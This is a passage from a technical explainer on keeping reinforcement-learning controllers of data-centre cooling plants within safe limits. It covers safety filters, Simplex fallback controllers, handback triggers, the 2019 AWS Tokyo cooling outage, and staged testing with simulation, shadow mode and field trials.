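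Here a₁, a₂ and so on are the parts of the command, and each g is the effect of one part. A neural network calculates the g values from the current condition of the plant. If the predicted reading is too high by an amount e, the corrected command is

new aᵢ = aᵢ − e × gᵢ / (g₁² + g₂² + …)

Suppose the air entering the servers in the example plant is at 18 °C, and the limit in normal operation is 19 °C. The agent's command would warm the supply water by 1 K and cut its flow by 10%. Each kelvin of warmer water raises the air temperature by 0.8 K, and each 10% cut in flow raises it by 0.6 K. The air would reach 19.4 °C, which is 0.4 K over the limit, so e is 0.4. The denominator is 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. The corrected command warms the water by 0.68 K and cuts the flow by 7.6%, which brings the air to exactly 19 °C.

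The nearest permitted command depends on the units. If the software measures flow in units of 1% instead of 10%, the same formula warms the water by 0.50 K and cuts the flow by almost 10%. Neither command is necessarily the cheapest, so an engineer should choose the scaling deliberately. The limit in the formula also needs its own margin, because the correction puts the reading right at the limit.

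Dalal and colleagues' formula assumes that a permitted command exists and that at most one limit requires a correction at a time. They consider this reasonable for an object avoiding walls, as in their simulations. Their agent broke no limits during training there. A chiller plant has dozens of limits, and a correction that cools the air could break a limit on flow. An algorithm that handles several constraints can deal with this, but it could still call for a fractional number of chillers, such as 1.7, when the plant can only run a whole number.

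The method also assumes that commands act quickly and that the limit leaves some margin for inertia. Stopping a chiller at 4,000 kW barely changes the temperature in the next five minutes, so a correction that looks only one step ahead would allow it.

Heat transfer in a server hall is also not linear. If the servers give off constant heat, air that warms by 10 K at full flow warms by 20 K at half flow, but a straight line fitted near full flow predicts only 15 K. *Toward Physics-Guided Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Green Data Center Cooling Control* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) replaces the straight line with a heat-balance equation. Its system, Safari, predicts the temperature each command would cause. If the prediction exceeds the limit, Safari searches for the closest command that would keep the temperature within it. The search took at most 0.2 seconds, well within the 15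 minutes between the agent's actions.

The heat equation can be fitted using data from safe operation alone, which is useful because few owners have records of overheated halls. When Wang and colleagues trained a neural network on safe data, it predicted unsafe temperatures poorly. Its average error fell below 0.5 °C only when the training data included random commands that had overheated the simulated hall. The heat equation's average error was below 0.9 °C without that data.

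In a simulation driven by computing loads from a real data centre, the results were:

| Controller | Total power | Violations | Median size of a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 110.7 kW | not reported | not reported |
| Agent with a penalty for overheating | 79.5 kW | 3,446 | 4.5 K |
| Safari | 81.3 kW | 42 | 0.65 K |
| Safari, assuming the fastest load rise on record | 82.2 kW | 18 | 0.34 K |

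The most cautious version used 3.4% more power than the agent with only a penalty but had about 99% fewer violations. In a separate test with a simpler load pattern, Safari had five violations in 50 days, while correction with a linear model had about a hundred times as many.

Even the best version broke the limit 18 times, because nobody knows the next load exactly. Wang and colleagues suggest that eliminating violations would take extra hardware, such as a standby cooling unit that blows cold air straight into the hot zone when the temperature nears the limit.

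### Limiting how fast the margin shrinks

A control barrier function measures how far the plant is from trouble. Its value h is positive while the plant is safe and negative once it has broken a limit. For water with a 15 °C limit, the simplest choice is h = 15 − T. A filter based on it allows a command only if

h(next) ≥ (1 − s) × h(now)

where s is a number above 0 and no greater than 1. At 13 °C the margin is 2 K. With s = 0.25, at least 1.5 K must remain after the next step, so the water may warm by at most 0.5 K.

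| Step | Warmest permitted temperature | Rise allowed in the next step |
|---|---|---|
| now | 13.00 °C | 0.50 K |
| 1 | 13.50 °C | 0.38 K |
| 2 | 13.88 °C | 0.28 K |
| 3 | 14.16 °C | 0.21 K |

The permitted rise shrinks as the water approaches the limit. According to *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025), a filter with s = 1 checks only whether the next state is safe, and a smaller s makes it intervene earlier. If the plant is already past its limit, that paper's filter requires steady progress back instead of an immediate return.

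The factor s applies to each step, so an engineer who changes the control interval also has to change s. If the example plant moved from five-minute to one-minute steps and kept s at 0.25, the water could warm by 1.5 K instead of 0.5 K in five minutes. To keep the old behaviour, s would have to be about 0.056.

Barrier filters are easy to program, but *Designing Control Barrier Functions Using a Dynamic Backup Policy* (2025) notes that a suitable h is generally hard to find. In every safe condition, at least one available command must satisfy the inequality. The function h = 15 − T fails this test if a chiller might trip. At full load, a trip warms the water by 2.5 K in five minutes whatever the agent does, so water at 13 °C would reach 15.5 °C. The inequality requires a command that limits the rise to 0.5 K, and none exists.

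*Reachability Barrier Networks* (2025) notes that barrier functions learned from data are often approximate and may have no formal guarantee, especially when commands have bounds. Cooling capacity sets such a bound, which tightens as chillers foul.

A backup plan can supply a better h. At full load on two chillers, the example plant can recover from a trip if the water is no warmer than 11.5 °C, so h becomes 11.5 − T. At 10.5 °C the margin is now 1 K, so the filter allows a rise of 0.25 K in the next step. At 13 °C the margin is negative, so the filter requires cooling.

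### Requiring a backup plan at every step

Before a predictive safety filter passes a command to the plant, it uses a model of the plant to find a backup plan. This plan is a sequence of commands that starts with the one being passed, keeps the plant within its limits over a fixed period and ends in a condition that a simple controller can maintain. The filter leaves the agent's command unchanged if it can start such a sequence, and otherwise replaces it with the closest command that can.

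The filter sends only the first command of the sequence and plans again at the next step. If the model is right, the rest of the old plan is still available, so the plant always has a safe option. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) explains that this guarantee depends on the controller being able to maintain the final condition. The review also describes a simpler version called model predictive shielding, which simulates one fixed backup plan from the state that the agent's command would lead to. If the simulation breaks a limit, the filter uses the backup instead of the command.

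At 3,000 kW with the water at 10 °C, such a filter would let the agent stop the example plant's second chiller, as long as the third is available to replace the one still running if it trips. If the third chiller is under repair and the stopped chiller's timer prevents a quick restart, a trip would leave no cooling. The water would then pass 14 °C in about nine minutes, so the filter keeps both chillers running. A filter that only predicted the temperature with every chiller working would produce the same result in both cases.

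For one chiller trip, the test can be just the earlier formula for the highest recoverable setpoint. The local control system could apply it to both the current supply temperature and the new setpoint, and check that the standby can cover the shortfall. The formula doesn't use the agent's ten neural networks, so the local system can still refuse a bad command when all of them are wrong, provided the capacities and start time used in the formula are correct.

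More elaborate filters need more computing. A barrier filter tests one step, and a filter based on sets of safe states can look up precomputed values. The predictive filter plans while the plant is running. That could be too slow for a robot, but a chiller plant that acts every five minutes probably has enough time.

The bigger difficulty is providing what the filter needs. *Physical AI* lists up-to-date estimates of the plant's condition with justified error bounds, feasible corrective actions, and a fallback for when the calculation fails. It warns that the calculation may have no solution close to a limit. The fallback also has to account for common causes of failure, because one dip in grid voltage can stop the running chillers and the standby at the same time.

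A predictive filter can also correct for an inaccurate model. *A predictive modular approach to constraint satisfaction under uncertainty* (2025) applies one to the continuous production of antibody medicines. The filter keeps each predicted value a distance θ inside its limit, and a second program learns how large θ should be to cover the uncertainty without restricting the process more than necessary. The paper assumes but does not prove that the filter's changes leave the process stable. In a chiller plant, this method could widen the margin as a condenser fouls, but it would adapt too slowly to help with a sudden fault.

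| Check | What it needs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Discard candidates | many candidates and a model that responds to commands | all the models share the same error |
| Correct the command | a model of how each command changes each reading | delayed effects, on/off commands, conflicting limits |
| Barrier function | a measure of safety that some command can always maintain | limited cooling capacity, sudden trips |
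| Predictive filter | a plant model and a working backup plan | the backup is unavailable or the model is out of date |

### Approving the agent instead of each command

Some recent methods test a trained agent once, before it takes control. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026) trained two agents in a building simulator. It certified that one of them would keep the building within its limits, with a margin of 2.003 °C, by using a bound on how sharply the neural network's output can change. The certified agent reduced comfort violations by 67% compared with rule-based control. The other agent produced the study's 27.6% energy saving, so the results don't show both benefits in one controller.

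Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *DEPLOY-RL*, tested agents for a simulated paper mill and a simulated chemical plant under stresses including sensor noise, delays, drift and sticking valves. Their software approves an agent, rejects it or abstains, in which case a conventional controller runs the plant. It approved or rejected 88.6% of agents. Of the agents it approved, 4.4% turned out to be unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best alternative.

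An approved agent still needs a check on each command. Besides the 4.4%, the standard itself allowed an agent to fail in up to 5% of the test scenarios. The statistical guarantee also assumes that the new agent comes from the same population as the agents used to calibrate the test, and Jang and colleagues say that a changing training process violates this assumption. An agent that retrains every day, like the one in Luo and colleagues' plants, would therefore need a new approval each day and might still fall outside the guarantee.

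### Violations and energy costs

A filter enforces only the limits on its list. In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Building Heating Control and Demand-side Flexibility*, Jüni, Montazeri and colleagues (2026) simulated heating a bedroom in a Swiss research building. The grid operator could request that the building stay within an energy budget for several hours. The filter divided the remaining energy by the remaining time and let the agent heat somewhat above or below that average, within a range that narrowed towards the end.

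| One month | Agent without filter | Agent with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Met every energy request | no | yes |
| Comfort violations (kelvin-hours) | 100.6 | 103.6 |
| Energy | 63.7 kWh | 69.0 kWh |
| Cost | 18.07 francs | 19.42 francs |

The filter made the agent meet every request, but energy use rose by 8% and comfort violations by 3%. The guarantee is relatively easy to give when the request is to use less energy, because closing the heating valve always saves energy. A data centre has no equally certain way to keep water below 15 °C. The same calculation would work for a yearly limit on chiller starts, since the software can always block further routine starts as long as it allows emergency ones.

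Strict checks can remove most of the savings. In Jadhav and Liu's replay of a year at the Frontier supercomputer, small adjustments within the physical limits saved an estimated 126.8 MWh. Capping the savings at the amount of waste the model had identified reduced the estimate to 82.1 MWh. Further filters excluded, among other things, changes too small to distinguish from the model's error. They left 13.4 MWh, which is the easiest figure to defend but only about a tenth of the first estimate.

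These effects are hard to compare across studies because researchers measure violations differently. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* gives three examples. One study reported an effect on comfort of less than 0.5 °C, another kept rooms within 1.2 °C of their setpoints, and a third predicted that fewer than 10% of occupants would be dissatisfied. An owner should ask how many times, by how much and for how long the controller breaches the limits in the plant's own envelope.

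An agent can also run for a long time without a separate filter. In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used an agent to control the fans and water valves of air-cooling units in two rooms of a commercial data centre in China. They handled the temperature limit through the reward and kept the agent's commands close to those in the plant's records. In about 2,000 hours of experiments, the agent improved the efficiency of these units by 14–21% without breaking a limit. On a small test rig with a stricter limit, two other learning methods performed poorly on thermal safety.

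The result is encouraging, but 2,000 hours is too short to rule out rare failures. If breaches occurred at random at an average rate of 13 a year, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in that time. In Wang and colleagues' simulation, the filter increased total power by only 3.4%, which seems a reasonable tradeoff for an owner who cannot risk waiting to find out the true rate.

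## Handing control back safely

When a safety filter finds no safe command, or the agent stops sending commands, something else has to run the plant. The engineer must decide what triggers this handback, what takes over, how the settings change and who may switch the agent on again. These decisions also limit the envelope, because the agent may take the plant only into conditions that its replacement can handle.

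### A simple controller behind a complex one

Simplex is the standard design for handing control back safely. Lui Sha set it out in a 2001 article, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity", and Crenshaw (2008) summarises the approach as a way to keep the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another. A complex controller that nobody can fully verify runs the system most of the time. A simple, trusted controller stands by, and a decision module chooses between them.

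Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with a program that sorts a list. A fast but unverified program sorts the list first, and a small checker tests whether the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, a slower program that has been proved correct sorts the list instead.

Commands to a physical plant are harder to check, because nobody can confirm in advance that a setpoint is the best one. Sha therefore checks only whether the simple controller could still stabilise the system after the command. In his example, the Boeing 777 has its own sophisticated flight controller and a secondary one based on the Boeing 747's, a design with more than 25 years of use. The sophisticated controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the secondary one can stabilise.

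The fallback can be much less capable than the controller it replaces. In Auto GCAS, which prevents aircraft from hitting the ground, the fallback is a single predefined roll and pull-up, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021). *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) recounts that engineers originally proposed Simplex for testing new controllers on critical systems and updating them while they ran. Simplex therefore suits an agent that retrains every day, since the plant gets a slightly different controller each morning.

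### What the fallback must be able to do

The main requirement is that the fallback can take over from every condition the envelope allows. Write R(h) for the conditions from which the fallback keeps a plant in health h within its limits, even after the stated failure. A command belongs in the envelope only if

x(t) ∈ R(h) at every moment until the next check

where x(t) is the condition of the plant after the command.

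The existing rule-based controller may not be good enough to take over safely. Suppose the example plant's controller waits ten minutes before replacing a tripped chiller, to avoid reacting to brief faults. Adding the five-minute start, the water warms for 15 minutes at full load, which raises its temperature by 7.5 K. The highest setpoint is then 15 − 0.5 − 0.5 − 7.5 = 6.5 °C instead of 11.5 °C, which takes about 250 kW more compressor power. Removing the delay after a trip would be much cheaper than running at the lower setpoint.

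Improving the fallback can also widen the envelope. *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) describes this as a trade-off between work done in advance and freedom for the main controller later. If the example plant's standby could start in three minutes instead of five, the highest setpoint would rise by 1 K to 12.5 °C, which would save about 50 kW at full load.

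The decision module also needs time to act. A common method, described in *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020), is to shrink the recoverable region by a margin equal to the fastest possible rate of change multiplied by the time between checks. At full load with no cooling, the example plant's water warms by 1 K a minute. Checking every five minutes would need a margin of 5 K, but checking every ten seconds would need less than 0.2 K. The decision module should therefore run far more often than the agent.

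### Warmer water with a faster agent

A fast agent can keep temperatures steadier than the fallback controller can, which can tempt operators to run the plant closer to its limits. In March 2026 Phaidra reported that its agent reduced temperature overshoots during sudden load increases by 75–80% compared with well-tuned PID control, in joint tests on liquid-cooled AI servers, including some at CoreWeave. The company says that facilities with this stability can safely raise their supply-water temperatures. Both the results and the conclusion come from the companies involved.

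Suppose a similar agent cuts the overshoot allowance in the example plant by 80%, from 0.5 to 0.1 K. The highest setpoint rises to 15 − 0.5 − 0.1 − 2.5 = 11.9 °C, which saves about 20 kW at full load. If the agent then hands back to the slower controller, the old overshoot returns but the water is still warm:

| | Agent in control | After handback |
|---|---|---|
| Setpoint | 11.9 °C | 11.9 °C |
| Thermometer error | 0.5 K | 0.5 K |
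| Overshoot | 0.1 K | 0.5 K |
| Warming after a chiller trip | 2.5 K | 2.5 K |
| Highest water temperature | 15.0 °C | 15.4 °C |

Lowering the setpoint during the handback doesn't help immediately, because two chillers at full load have no spare capacity to cool the water further. The fallback has to start the third chiller. If it does so at once, even a trip 48 seconds later doesn't breach the limit, because the third chiller is already starting.

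This brief exposure matters because a dip in grid voltage could stop the agent's server and a chiller in the same second. If chiller trips were unrelated to handbacks, then with fifty handbacks a year and one trip a year for each running chiller, the two would coincide less than once in 6,000 years. The higher setpoint saves 20 kW, which doesn't seem worth the risk. The faster standby start saves more than twice as much, and the plant keeps that benefit when the agent stops.

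Phaidra's announcement doesn't describe what happens to the warmer water after a handback. Its claim is plausible while the agent is working, but the PID control that the agent replaces reacts minutes later. The company says overheated processors slow down to protect themselves, so the result could be slower computing instead of damage. An owner might accept that, but should decide before raising the water temperature.

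### What triggers a handback

Luo and colleagues' agent handed back control automatically after a large enough breach, or when a software bug or conflicting constraints left it with no command to send. Either their team or Trane could also stop it manually whenever they were uncomfortable with its choices.

Waiting for a breach is reasonable in an ordinary building, where the result may be a slightly warm room. In the example plant, a trigger of 15.2 °C would be too late, because the servers would already be too warm and the fallback might need another five minutes to bring a chiller online.

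In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) trigger the switch earlier. Their decision module for a delivery robot predicts where the learned controller's next command would take the robot, and switches before the robot reaches a state in which the fallback's guarantees no longer hold. For the example plant, a suitable trigger in normal running is a supply reading above 12.0 °C, the highest setpoint plus the allowed overshoot. After a chiller trip the water will pass 12.0 °C anyway, so the trip signal should trigger the backup plan directly.

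Poor performance can also be a reason to hand control back. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, advises owners to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems when the AI's output falls below performance or safety standards. The guidance covers computers that control physical equipment, including building management systems. A cooling plant, for example, could return to its old rules if the agent used more energy over a week than those rules would have.

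### The AWS failure in Tokyo

A fallback can fail along with the system it is supposed to replace. This happened on 23 August 2019 at a Tokyo data centre of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon EC2 and Amazon EBS Service Event* (2019).

The cooling control system ran on several host computers so it could survive losing one. While it was moving away from one host, a bug in third-party code made it exchange far too many messages with the cooling equipment, and the control system stopped responding. AWS had designed its cooling to switch to maximum if the control system failed. This worked in most of the data centre, but in a small part the cooling shut down instead.

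Staff then tried to bypass the control system with a "purge" mode that quickly blows out hot air, but this also failed in the affected areas. Without the control system they had very little information about the cooling equipment's condition, so they had to inspect and reset the affected machines by hand. They found that some programmable logic controllers (PLCs), the small industrial computers that operate the air-handling units, had also stopped responding. Both maximum cooling and purge mode needed those PLCs.

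Servers began to shut down from the heat at 12:36, and cooling returned at 15:21. Most of the affected servers and storage had recovered by 18:30, but AWS had to retire some hardware.

Sha requires that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple controller. In Tokyo, the control system's problems spread to the PLCs that the fallbacks relied on. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) similarly notes that the original version of Simplex protects only against faults in the complex controller, and that this protection is lost if the simple controller or the decision module crashes. AWS doesn't describe the Tokyo control system as a learning agent, so conventional software needs an independent fallback too.

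AWS disabled the type of host changeover that had triggered the bug and trained its local staff to recognise a similar failure and reset the system. It also began changing the air-handling units so that purge mode would bypass the PLCs completely, as it already did in the company's newest designs.

An engineer can look for such shared parts by listing what each fallback needs. For the example plant, the list could start like this:

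| Fallback | What has to work |
|---|---|
| Rule-based controller | control computer, plant network, supply thermometer, chillers' own controls |
| Chillers fixed at 10 °C | chillers' own controls and thermometers |
| Technician starts chillers at their panels | chillers' own controls, somebody on site |
| Shedding computing load | server management network, permission to stop servers |

The first three depend on the chillers' own controls, so a fault shared by those controls, like the one that blocked automatic restarts at Azure's Sydney site, could disable all three at once. Only shedding load works without those controls. A fallback that the plant network triggers also needs a way to start when the network is down. Each chiller could have a timer that the control computer keeps resetting, and could switch itself to 10 °C when the resets stop.

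Maximum cooling isn't always safe for the chillers either. If the fallback started all three at a load of 3,000 kW, each would run at 29% of capacity and could surge on a humid day. The fallback should start the third chiller only when the load is high enough, about 5,250 kW in the example plant.

If there are several fallbacks, the software has to choose between them. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) studies Simplex designs with several fallbacks, each with its own recoverable region. A fixed order is probably enough for a chiller plant. The software would start with the rule-based controller and move down the table whenever the current fallback needs a part that has failed.

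### Changing over without a jump

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* points out that Simplex switches to the backup abruptly. Settings can therefore jump at handback. Google included smooth transfers among its eight safety mechanisms to prevent such jumps.

Suppose the agent is supplying water at 9 °C and the rule-based controller would set 11 °C. An immediate change would use up 2 K of reserve just when something has gone wrong with the agent. At the limit given earlier, 0.5 K per five-minute step, the change takes 20 minutes, so the operator has time to look at the plant first. If the rule-based controller calls for colder water, it can move by 1.5 K per step. It should start an extra chiller immediately when the plant needs one, because keeping the servers cool matters more than a smooth transfer.

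The new controller also needs a record of what the old one did. If the agent started a chiller five minutes before the handback, a rule-based controller without that record might stop it, and the two-hour rule would then keep it off. The local control system should store the switching times, whichever controller is in charge.

A PID loop inside the rule-based controller adds up past errors. If it keeps doing this while the agent is in control, it may fully open or close a valve when it takes over again. Engineers avoid this by making the idle loop follow the agent's commands, so that its first command matches the agent's last one.

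### When the connection fails

Many agents run in the cloud, so a broken connection leaves the plant running on the last settings it received. Those settings may be fine for hours on a quiet night, but they can quickly become dangerous if the load changes.

Suppose one chiller in the example plant is carrying 3,000 kW with the water at 11.5 °C. The connection fails, and then a large computing job raises the load to 7,000 kW. If the local system waits ten minutes for a new command before starting a second chiller, the water reaches 16.5 °C by the time it sends the start order and 19 °C by the time the chiller is running. The local system should therefore start chillers based on its own measurement of the load, without waiting for the agent. It can then tolerate two missed commands before taking control back, so short network faults don't keep interrupting the agent.

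CISA warns that cloud control can add delays and security risks, and suggests asking suppliers whether their products can run on site or without constant internet access. It also prefers designs that send data out of the plant's network without giving outside systems permanent access to it. That is easy for software that only gives advice, but an agent that writes setpoints has to get its commands into that network. The plant's computer could fetch them every five minutes, which avoids a permanent incoming connection. The computer would still have to check each command, because an attacker could have changed it at the source.

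### Switching the agent on again

In Luo and colleagues' plants, the rule-based controller ran by default. The plant accepted the agent's commands only after an operator flipped a switch at the building management system. After a manual stop, Trane had to flip the switch again.

Simplex can return control to the main controller automatically, but not as soon as the plant is back inside the envelope. In *SOTER* (2018), a framework for programming safe robots, the region in which the main controller may regain control is smaller than the one in which it may keep control. This stops a system near the boundary from switching back and forth. Jäger and colleagues also require a minimum time under the fallback, because rapid switching between two controllers can make a system unstable even if each is stable on its own.

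For the example plant, the fallback could take over at 12.0 °C and return control only after the reading has stayed below 11.0 °C for two hours. This wait matches the chillers' timer. Luo and colleagues also discarded two hours of data after each handover, so that one controller's effects wouldn't count in the other's results.

Returning control to the agent automatically makes sense after a lost connection, because the software can detect when the connection is restored. After a breach of the operating envelope, the agent still has the model that caused the breach and may repeat the mistake, so a person should find the cause before control is returned.

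| Trigger | What takes over | Who switches the agent on again |
|---|---|---|
| Supply reading above 12.0 °C in normal running | rule-based controller | operator, after an engineer finds the cause |
| No permitted command | rule-based controller | operator, after an engineer repairs the rules |
| No new command for ten minutes | rule-based controller | software, after two hours with a steady connection |
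| No reliable supply temperature | chillers fixed at 10 °C | operator, after a technician checks the sensors |
| Operator stops the agent | rule-based controller | operator |

An operator under pressure to save energy may switch the agent back on without waiting for the engineer. The software could prompt for a written reason, which would at least leave a record for whoever investigates the next handback.

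### Keeping the staff ready

CISA warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. Bainbridge made the same argument about automation in 1983. In a cooling plant, a delay of a few minutes can be enough for the data hall to overheat.

After a complete loss of cooling at full load, the example plant's water warms from 11.5 °C to the 20 °C restart limit in eight and a half minutes. If restarting a chiller takes five minutes and a technician first spends four minutes looking for the procedure, the technician won't be ready until nine minutes have passed. By then the water is at 20.5 °C and the chiller won't start.

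Regular handbacks keep the fallback in use. During their tests, Luo and colleagues alternated daily between the agent and the rule-based controller to compare energy use. The fallback therefore ran the plant every other day, so any fault in it would probably have shown up quickly. A permanent installation could hand back control for one day a month and lose only about 3% of the agent's savings.

Technicians don't learn to run the plant by hand during a day under the rule-based controller, so they also need practice at the chiller panels. CISA suggests training staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as vibration, voltage or their own senses. Staff would need the same skills in a failure like the one in Tokyo, where the usual displays were no help.

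CISA also advises limiting active control by AI without a human in the loop. Taken literally, this would require an operator to approve 288 commands a day in the example plant, who would probably soon stop reading them. The guidance allows for human intervention at safety thresholds or changes of state, which is more practical. An operator could approve planned chiller stops and changes to free cooling, while the agent adjusts temperatures without approval.

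The guidance is voluntary. Its firmest warning is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for such equipment. Under that advice, a language model might propose a setpoint but should not decide when to hand control back.

### Should the plant be able to run without its AI?

Talib asks whether AI should be mission-critical or whether the plant should be able to run safely, though less efficiently, without it. For a plant like the example, the second option is clearly better, because keeping the water cold enough for the slower controller takes about 20 kW extra at full load, or less than 2% of the compressor power. CISA likewise asks for a way to return every AI-enabled process to traditional automation or manual control.

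The case for depending on AI is stronger at sites full of liquid-cooled AI servers, where the load can jump within seconds. Phaidra says operators there compensate for slow PID control by overcooling, which wastes energy and limits how much computing they can do. It claims that warmer coolant could bring a one-gigawatt site billions in extra revenue a year. Even if the true figure is a small fraction of that, few owners would keep the coolant cold all year to prepare for a brief agent outage.

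Installing a second copy of the agent protects against a broken server, but *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that duplicate systems remain vulnerable to shared design faults, which are common in learned components. For example, both copies would share any error in how the model handles warm water. Redundancy can also introduce faults, as in Tokyo, where the bug appeared during a changeover between hosts.

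A better option would be to cap the servers' power when the agent stops, so that the heat load cannot rise faster than PID control can follow, and to remove the cap when the agent returns. The site would lose some computing but stay safe without the agent. The cap would have to take effect within seconds and work without the agent or its network connection. An owner who can't arrange that should keep the water cold enough for the PID controller from the start.

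## Testing the envelope and widening it

The 11.5 °C limit, the handback at 12.0 °C and the five-minute standby start are only calculations and assumptions until somebody tests them. The tests should start where a mistake does no harm. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a typical order: tests on stored data, stress tests in a simulator, replay through a model of the plant, advice without control, then limited control. Full control comes only after the staff have tested the monitoring and the return to the old controller.

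For the example plant, the steps could be:

| Step | What the agent does | Go on when |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation with injected faults | runs a simulated plant | the true supply temperature stays at or below 15 °C after every stated failure, and every handback works |
| Advice without control | computes commands for four weeks that nobody carries out | fewer than 1 step in 1,000 has no permitted command, and an operator has reviewed every disagreement about a chiller |
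| Narrow control | moves the supply setpoint between 9 and 11 °C on alternate days for three months | the agent causes no breach, and a deliberate chiller trip at full load warms the water by at most 2.5 K |
| Stepwise widening | gains one new freedom at a time | it meets the criteria for narrow control again in the wider range |

The owner may prefer other numbers but should write them down before each step begins. Otherwise the owner may be tempted to relax a criterion that the agent has just missed.

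### Simulation with injected faults

The engineer could start with eight faults: a chiller trip, a standby that doesn't start, a standby at 80% of capacity, a supply thermometer that reads 1 K low, a stuck thermometer, a stopped tower fan, a lost connection and a sudden jump in load. Testing them alone and in pairs gives 36 cases. Running each case at four heat loads and three starting temperatures takes 432 runs. If each run covers four hours and the simulator is 100 times faster than the plant, the whole set takes about 17 hours.

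Testing pairs of faults is worth the extra time because some faults, such as a chiller trip and a thermometer that reads 1 K low, cause a breach only when they occur together. The envelope covers only one stated failure, so for each such pair the engineer has to decide whether to widen a margin or record and accept the risk.

Runs like these take the plant outside normal operation, where many simulators are wrong. Guo and Barooah found that their chiller model produced condenser water at 90 °C because it has no limit on heat transfer and passes all the heat to the water, however little water there is. An agent trained on this model could save pump power by cutting the condenser flow to a tenth and receive no penalty for the lost cooling.

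Their corrected model gives each heat exchanger a highest outlet temperature, which limits the heat it can pass:

maximum heat = flow × 4.19 × (highest outlet temperature − inlet temperature)

The model then delivers as much of the required cooling as the heat exchangers can handle. Suppose a chiller in the example plant rejects 4,000 kW to 191 kg/s of condenser water that enters at 29 °C, and the highest outlet temperature is 48.9 °C. At a tenth of the flow, the water in the uncorrected model would warm by 50 K, to 79 °C, and the chiller would still deliver full cooling. With the correction, the condenser can reject only about 1,600 kW. The chiller then delivers less than half its cooling, the supply water warms, and the agent's reward falls as it should. A real chiller would probably trip on high pressure first, so the simulator should include that trip too.

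A simulator built from records can get the direction of an effect wrong. In one that Ali and colleagues built from hotel logs, valve opening and energy use moved in opposite directions on 26 of 45 units, although they rose and fell together in the raw data. Changing one command at a time and checking the response, as Luo and colleagues did with their neural networks, would catch this kind of error.

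### When the simulator matches only the old controller

A simulator that closely matches past operation may still be unreliable for the agent. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) analyses an agent that ran the heating network of a research factory in Germany. Over two days, its training simulator had matched the plant's total electricity use to within 6% and its gas use to within 5%.

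| | Rules, 90 simulated days | Agent, 90 simulated days | Rules, 3 real days | Agent, 3 real days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortfall below target temperature (K) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Operating cost (cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Energy efficiency (%) | 69.7 | 72.1 | 74.7 | 72.4 |

Under the old rules, the temperature shortfall was the same in the simulator and the factory, but under the agent it was almost four times as large in the factory. Unlike the old rules, the agent kept switching a heat store between charging and discharging and never ran one of the two combined heat and power units. The simulator's agreement with the factory on two-day energy totals was evidently a poor guide to how temperatures would behave under that kind of control.

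The test lasted only three days, and the storage temperatures differed at the start of each run. Still, the result is a good reason to use simulation to reject unsafe agents and to measure energy savings on the real plant. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) adds that simplified assumptions about load inflate simulated performance. Most published results have this weakness. One earlier review, cited in *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control*, found that only 11% of studies of reinforcement learning in buildings had tried it in a real building.

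### Advice without control

Shadow mode, in which nobody carries out the agent's commands, mostly reveals practical mistakes. Ali and colleagues began their hotel trial in September 2026. In the live data, the fans of small room units were off in 23% of control cycles, but in the training records they were always on. The agent also tended to open these units' valves fully or close them completely. Nobody could yet calculate a saving because an energy meter was broken.

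Shadow mode gives no evidence about the results of an agent's actions, because each new reading reflects only the old controller's choices. Ali and colleagues conclude that replaying sixty days of data can show that an agent is fit to take control, but that a live pilot is needed to show that it performs better than the old controller.

Their software allows a unit to leave shadow mode after at least five hours if the predicted violation rate is below 40%, and sends it back if the measured rate reaches 60%. These limits could be tolerable for hotel rooms, but they are far too loose for servers.

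For the example plant, four weeks contain 8,064 five-minute steps, so the proposed criterion allows at most eight steps without a permitted command. Operators should concentrate on cases where the agent would have started or stopped a chiller and the old controller didn't, because those decisions can't be reversed quickly.

Before Google gave its agent control, operators checked the system's recommendations and carried them out by hand, starting in 2016. According to Gamble and Gao, the operators learned some new practices, such as spreading the load over more equipment, but found that the work took too much effort. Unlike shadow mode, this approach gives evidence about results, though only for the recommendations that operators accept.

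### What field trials have found

| Trial | Compared with | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, university | the rule-based controller on alternate days, for three months | 9% |
| Luo and colleagues, mixed-use building | the same | 13% |
| Google data centres | the plants' own past efficiency | 12% at launch, about 30% nine months later |
| Zhan and colleagues, two server rooms | the old controllers at similar server loads | 14–21% |

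Luo and colleagues had the strongest experimental design. They alternated the two controllers daily. Because a week has an odd number of days, each controller ran on every weekday once a fortnight, and both had similar weather. The team also grouped the hours by outdoor temperature and cooling load, compared the controllers only within each group, and weighted the differences by the time spent in each group. Rawat, who identifies which of the two savings came from which site, describes the work as two field experiments rather than a lasting deployment.

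Even so, savings over a whole year may differ from the 9% and 13% in the trials. Both trials ran between the cool and warm seasons, and the agent saved less when the weather was hot and the load high. But engineers had tuned the rule-based controllers beforehand, so an average plant might have saved more. Savings also grew during the trials. Luo and colleagues suggest that more data, software fixes and cooler weather may have contributed, but they had no time to test these separately.

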